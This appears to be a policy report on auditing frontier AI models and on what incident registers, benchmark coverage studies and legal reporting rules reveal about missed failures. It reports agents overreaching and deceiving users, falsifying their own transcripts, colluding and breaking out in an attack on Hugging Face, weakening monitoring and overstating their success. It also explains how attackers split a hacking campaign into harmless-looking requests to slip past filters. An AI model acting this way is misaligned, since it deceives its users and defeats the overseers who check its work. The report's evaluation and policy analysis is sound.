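All of these arrangements depend on the company's consent, but Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the law as the first in any US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026).

A company with a legal duty to be audited cannot refuse an audit altogether, so its auditors should worry less about staying on good terms with it. The duty alone would not settle a dispute like Apollo's. Even a long, compulsory annual audit could be too narrow if the company decided which models and records the auditors could examine.

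Brundage and colleagues suggest a remedy from financial auditing. When a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should draw an adverse inference, which means counting the refusal against the company. If OpenAI withheld records of internal use, for example, Apollo would treat the third claim as doubtful, not just unexamined. Companies would need a fair way to contest such a finding, since some refusals are justified.

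### The case for keeping limits

Security is the strongest reason for a company to refuse assessors access, because every additional person with access is another possible route to a model's weights. Redacting a working attack method from a public report is also sensible. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) discuss technical safeguards for remote assessments, which have to protect both the evaluators and the developer's data. Having assessors work on the premises, on devices the company controls, is also a way to reduce the risk of leaks.

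But working on company devices can expose the assessors' methods. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators need privacy too. If the developer sees the test questions, it could train its next model to pass, even unintentionally, and the test loses value. Brundage and colleagues want secure environments that let assessors run tests without the company watching, but prevent them from taking the model away. OpenMined, which builds privacy software, has tried such a system with Anthropic and the UK institute, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

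Trade secrets raise a related problem, especially when one assessor works for several rivals. Companies considering a merger deal with this through "clean teams", whose members see confidential material but take no part in decisions where knowing it would create a conflict. Apollo Research argues that an assessor can likewise examine sensitive material and publish only a conclusion. That protects the secret, but readers have to trust the assessor's judgement.

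Besides the assessor's fee, deeper access takes up the developer's staff time. Staff have to prepare records, supervise visitors and answer questions, and the people best able to do this may be safety researchers whose time is already scarce. Apollo concedes that developers understand their own training runs far better than outsiders can. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, concludes that outside assessments complement internal safety work but can't replace it. This is a good argument for keeping strong internal teams but a weaker one against using outsiders, because OpenAI's internal knowledge did not prevent the attack in July.

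The fees themselves look small for the largest companies. A first-level audit would cost an estimated $600,000 at most, so a developer could have 20 models audited for $12 million or less. Even one such audit could be a heavy burden for a small developer, which is a reason to reserve the deepest audits for the companies with the most capable models.

Assessors who spend months inside a company may also become too sympathetic to it. They eat lunch with the people they are assessing, depend on them for explanations and may hope to work there one day. Refusing payment doesn't remove the conflict of interest. Transluce is taking no money from OpenAI for its pilot, but it hopes to return in 2027 with broader access, and OpenAI will decide how much it gets. METR has admitted that wanting to keep such access affected how it wrote about OpenAI.

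Brundage and colleagues recommend public registers of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and a ban on lead auditors holding shares in a company they audit. They also want researchers to find ways to pay auditors without relying on the audited company. Strict rules would shrink an already small pool of experts, many of whom own shares in AI companies. They would therefore allow a recent employee to work on a narrow technical part of an audit, as long as someone else leads it.

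## What incident records and coverage studies add

The cases so far can't show whether assessments miss serious failures more often than minor ones, because that requires counts of both. Some counts come from incident registers, and others from studies that compare what tests cover with a list of risks.

### METR's register of agent incidents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is a register of cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. METR built it for the *Frontier Risk Report* and adds cases as it finds them. The register had 44 cases in the spring, and The Decoder still gave that number in late July.

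METR scores each incident for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and for deception (what it did to avoid detection). Both scales have four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. Claude Opus 4.7 then scores each incident within its tier, based on how hard it would have been for a person to do the same and how hard the deception would have been to discover.

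Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught every case. That conclusion looks less certain after July, when some of OpenAI's agents falsified entries in their own transcripts, though only in small trials.

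The register draws on three sources. METR's own capability tests supplied 18 incidents, which METR picked after a quick review as the most interesting of more than 100 solutions it had judged to be cheating. Another 24 came from public documents, and METR believes that most of these happened in real use. Companies in the spring assessment shared the last two anonymously.

At least 18 of the 44 therefore came to light in bounded tests, although METR had to look beyond the scores to find them.

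Anthropic's system cards supplied 21 of the 24 public cases, including 13 about a single model, Mythos Preview. An OpenAI blog post supplied the other three. The difference is more likely because Anthropic described more incidents in enough detail for METR to include them in the register than because its agents misbehave more often. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies kept to themselves or never noticed.

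The register is a poor guide to what assessments miss. It excludes tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, so it leaves out many of the cases where an assessment worked. It also has no scale for how many people an incident affected or how long the failure took to develop, so it can't show whether slow or complicated failures tend to be the serious ones.

### Benchmarks and the EU's list of risks

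Coverage studies examine the tests rather than the incidents. The EU's Code of Practice lists 13 capabilities and nine propensities, or behavioural tendencies, that can contribute to large-scale risks. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) counted how many questions in six well-known benchmarks relate to each one. Experts labelled a sample of 597 questions, and the team then used Gemini 2.5 Flash, the AI model whose labels best matched the experts', to label all 194,955.

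| Capability or tendency | Questions |
|---|---|
| Stating false information as fact | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving people | 642 |
| Offensive hacking | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | 17 |
| Pursuing goals harmfully or seeking power | 15 |
| Acting autonomously | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Copying, improving or modifying itself | 0 |
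| Automating AI research | 0 |
| Colluding with other AI systems | 0 |
| Conflict or poor coordination with other AI systems | 0 |

*Questions in six benchmarks that bear on selected items from the EU's list*

The last two rows are cross-system failures by definition, and the six benchmarks have no questions on either. A year after the study, OpenAI's agents colluded in the attack on Hugging Face.

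Some of the larger counts overstate what the benchmarks cover. Prandi and colleagues count 844 questions relevant to loss of control, but 813 of them come under misalignment, and most of those are philosophy exam questions about ethical theories. Excluding all 813 leaves 31 questions out of nearly 195,000. Most of the questions they count under false information are also ordinary exam questions, where they treat a wrong answer as a fabrication.

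However, these six benchmarks are a small part of what developers test, and most of them measure general knowledge and reasoning. Prandi and colleagues found in their own survey that OpenAI and Anthropic used tests from SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, but none of those tests are among the six. They also left out confidential testing by organisations such as METR and Apollo. They argue that tests the public can't inspect do little for accountability, which is fair, but a confidential test can still reveal that a model is dangerous.

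Counting questions is also a crude way to measure coverage. A simulated company network that takes an agent days to break into would count for no more than one exam question. Exam questions are also a poor way to find out whether an agent would evade oversight, because they give it no oversight to evade. The study is therefore good evidence that a high score on these benchmarks shows almost nothing about loss of control, but much weaker evidence about whole assessments, which in 2026 routinely include agents working in simulated environments.

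A coverage study can only identify failures that a test suite is certain to miss because it has no questions about them. A suite with a thousand questions about collusion might still fail to detect it.

### An espionage campaign made of small requests

A test can cover the right subject but examine it in pieces that are too small. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be state-sponsored had used Claude in an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations and broken into a few of them. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis by the think tank IAPS, reports that people directed and supervised the work while Claude carried out most of the operations on its own. The attackers divided the campaign into small tasks and presented them as legitimate security work.

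Many safety tests send a model one harmful request and record whether it refuses. Such a test would not have measured this danger, because many of the requests looked harmless by themselves. Hacking tests involve many steps, but they usually measure whether a model can complete an attack, not whether it detects that somebody is using it for one.

Suppose a filter flags 1 per cent of an honest security tester's requests and 2 per cent of the attackers' requests. A single flag is almost useless for telling them apart. Over 5,000 requests each, the tester would trigger about 50 flags and the attackers about 100, a difference far too large to be due to chance. A monitor that adds up the flags on each account could therefore find attackers that a monitor judging each request separately would miss. The attackers would probably respond by spreading their requests over many accounts.

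Anthropic detected the campaign by monitoring how people used its models. Testers could check for the same weakness before release by writing a whole campaign, splitting it into innocent-looking requests and recording how far the model gets before it refuses or a monitor flags the activity. This would take planning but could easily fit into two weeks.

### How failures get into a record

The public record depends heavily on who noticed a failure and who chose to talk about it. Entries in the AI Incident Database (*Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*) had reached number 1697 by September 2026. That entry concerns a police officer who reportedly used a licence-plate reader system to track a woman and her romantic partners. The database's page *AI evaluation organizations* lists the break-in by Claude Opus 4.7 during one of Anthropic's hacking tests. A simple count gives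 these two incidents equal weight, although only the second relates to safety assessments of advanced models.

The database dates the Opus 4.7 entry to 30 July, but Anthropic had already found the run by 24 July. A monthly chart of entries would therefore reflect when failures were disclosed more than when they happened. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has a monitor that uses AI to generate entries from news articles. One entry, *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026), covers break-outs at both OpenAI and Anthropic, so even the number of incidents depends on which record one uses.

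Users notice some failures much more easily than others. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects public posts about misbehaving agents and uses a language model to sort them. Its 3,607 published reports are unverified. They include 1,566 cases of overeagerness and 622 of destructive actions, but only 15 of hidden backdoors. Agents may rarely plant backdoors, but users are also much less likely to notice and report a hidden backdoor than a deleted folder.

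Only 121 of those reports, or 3.4 per cent, describe harm that the classifier rated as severe. Companies' private records are evidently much larger than the public ones. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Many may turn out to be trivial, but if one in a hundred warranted a public entry, that would still add hundreds.

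These biases can badly distort what incident records show. In the earlier example of a model with 100 failures, testers missed 24 of the 80 simple ones and 16 of the 20 complex ones. If the developer fixes everything the testers find, and each remaining failure leads to one recorded incident, complex failures make up 40 per cent of the record, twice their original share. But if people notice complex failures only a quarter as often as simple ones, that share drops to 14 per cent, and the record no longer shows that testers were worse at finding complex failures.

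The opposite error is possible too. Suppose the testers find 60 per cent of each kind, leaving 32 simple failures and eight complex ones. If complex failures attract nearly three times as much notice, perhaps because they make better news stories, they will again make up about 40 per cent of the record, and someone who saw only the record could not tell whether the testers were biased.

### Data that would give a miss rate

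The miss rate is the share of a system's failures that testers missed, counting only failures the system had when they assessed it. Incident records reveal some of the missed failures. To calculate the rate, researchers also need a count of the failures testers found, including those the developer quietly fixed, and an estimate of the failures nobody has found.

Capture–recapture, a method biologists use to estimate how many animals they haven't seen, could help estimate how many failures an assessment missed. Suppose Tern finds 30 failures in Alder's agent and a second team, searching independently, finds 40, of which 20 are also on Tern's list. Tern has found half of the second team's failures. If those failures are typical of the rest, Tern has found half of all the failures, and there are 60 in total. The two teams have found 50 between them, so about ten remain.

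The estimate is too low if both teams overlook the same kinds of failure, as they would if neither ran the agent for longer than a day. The second team therefore needs a wider scope than the first. It should also examine a random sample of assessed systems, because re-examining only those that have caused trouble would make testers seem worse than they are.

To find out whether testers miss serious failures more often than minor ones, researchers then have to rate the severity of each failure, ideally without knowing whether the first team caught it, because hindsight may make the missed ones look worse. There may still be too few failures to tell. If testers had missed nine of 15 serious failures, the miss rate would be 60 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 32 to 84 per cent. A miss rate of 40 per cent for minor failures would fall within that range, so the difference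 could be due to chance.

Researchers have started to collect some of the necessary data. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real transcripts from SWE-chat, a public dataset, and from the researchers' own coding agents. In 1.9 per cent of the SWE-chat sessions, the agent seriously weakened monitoring or review without the user's permission. In 1.8 per cent, it seriously overstated its success, for example by saying that unfinished work was done.

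Unlike a register, this study counted the sessions in which nothing went wrong, so it can give a rate. At a rate of 1.9 per cent, about 160 independent sessions would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one serious case of weakened monitoring. A short test could find such a case if it used realistic work and checked for weakened monitoring. Comparing this rate with pre-release results would also require each agent developer's own measurements, which are missing. OpenAI has published that kind of comparison for its own chatbots, but outsiders rarely have both sets of numbers for the same system.

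### The legal threshold for reporting

Mandatory reports could reduce the bias from relying on companies to volunteer information. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. On 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the office, told a legislative hearing that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. He said this more than two weeks before METR and OpenAI published their detailed accounts.

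*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why the reporting threshold is so hard to reach. California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident using the same four categories. Three of these require actual harm, such as bodily injury or more than a billion dollars in damage, so an attack that only steals data and passwords falls outside them.

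The fourth category does not require injury, but it has three conditions. The model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, it must have done so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and the behaviour must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena thought in July that the first two conditions were arguably met. METR later found that agents had falsified their records, which makes the first more plausible, although the agents were mainly trying to fool a scoring program. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because the California State Assembly describes a catastrophic risk as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

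A developer has to report an incident only if it reveals a higher risk of catastrophe, but officials may need a detailed report to judge whether it does. The harm-based categories have a different weakness, since the public would probably hear about an AI system that killed more than 50 people even if no law required a report.

The law's reporting threshold excluded the most informative incidents of the summer. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that similar break-outs at Anthropic and Meta did not trigger the law either. The Office of Emergency Services says the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". A narrow rule saves officials from sorting through thousands of minor events.

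*What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, rated the same events quite differently. It placed the summer's incidents at Level 2 on a five-level loss-of-control scale that starts at 0 for normal operation. The scale takes into account warning signs such as deception and unauthorised acquisition of resources, while most of California's definition depends on injury and damage. A study that used the state's reports to decide which failures were serious would leave out the attack.

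California's second reporting channel might catch some of what the first misses. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they set. The word "any" weakens this requirement. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a duty to report depends on an assessment, and the law sets no minimum for that assessment, a company has a reason to do it badly or skip it.

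Rules also have little effect if companies don't follow them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

In Europe, OpenAI did notify the authorities about the attack. But *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, points out that EU rules don't require an outside investigation, or require developers to routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry. GovAI made seven recommendations in September 2026.

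| GovAI's recommendation | A gap from 2026 that it might have filled |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | OpenAI's alert of 27 June, before the attack |
| Cover incidents in training, testing and internal use | The attack itself, and Anthropic's break-ins |
| Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases | How training led to the behaviour, which METR could not examine in August |
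| Require more reliable attribution of agents | Who was running agents found on public websites |
| Specify what data developers must preserve | The message board that OpenAI erased when it rebuilt its server |
| Pilot legal protection for candid, early reports | Possibly the sightings at OpenAI in May |
| Require plans to fix failures, check them and share the lessons | Outside checks on OpenAI's promised improvements |

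*GovAI's seven recommendations. GovAI did not supply the examples in the second column.*

The first two would reduce bias in the record the most, because they would add failures that caused no injury and models that never reached the public. Better attribution would help outsiders who find agents operating outside of tests. Transluce has published a case in which agents seemed to be searching five archives of historical newspapers, but it could not identify the model or the operator. Without that information, nobody can look up the model's earlier test results.

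Near misses are the hardest part to put into law, because a rule covering every security alert could give officials more reports than they can handle, and a rule covering only alarming alerts would leave companies to decide what is alarming. Arnold and Llerena suggest regular reports that combine and anonymise less urgent events, with fast notice for the few that need a quick response. Combined reports would take less work to write, but they would make it harder to link an incident to a particular model's tests.

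Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the summer, which would set a national requirement to report critical safety incidents and create an undersecretary of commerce to receive the reports, according to CFO Dive. How useful the reports would be as data depends on whether the act copies the states' definition of such incidents.

GovAI's seven recommendations do not specifically include having developers attach the results of earlier assessments to incident reports. A short form could record which tests the model had been through, how long they lasted, what was out of scope and whether any result had pointed to the problem. The developer would already have most of this information. After a few years of such reports, researchers could at least compare how often serious and minor incidents had been preceded by a warning in testing, though they would still need to search separately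 for systems that had caused no trouble.
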